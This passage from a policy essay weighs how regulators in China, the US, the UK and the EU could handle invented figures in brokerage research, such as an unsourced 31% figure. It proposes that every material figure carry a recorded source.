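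Supporters of specific rules can answer that a general duty does not tell a firm what to do in practice. China's code already required a reviewer for every report, and Founder Securities still published its note with the wrong date. American firms know that AI is a compliance problem. *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026) covers a survey in which 85% of firms called AI a top compliance priority, compared with 37% for cybersecurity. Yet few have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happened, and asked the FCA for practical guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI.

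The 31% figure is already unlawful under existing rules, and a ban on "unverified" AI data would add little until someone defines verification. The main weakness is that keeping logs is optional, which puts careful firms at a disadvantage. A broker that keeps logs gives examiners proof of its mistakes, while one that keeps none can plausibly blame an invented number on a lost email or a misheard phone call.

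A narrow rule that doesn't mention AI could fix this. FINRA already requires brokers to record the source of every chart, and will soon require the same for projections. If that requirement covered every material figure in a research note, the Tarn analyst would have to record where the 31% came from before publishing it, and would discover when looking for a source that there wasn't one. The rule would burden every broker, including those that never use AI, and a careless analyst could still enter "company filing" without opening it. But an examiner could disprove that entry by searching one document, and the EU's duty to substantiate a recommendation already puts much of the same burden on firms.
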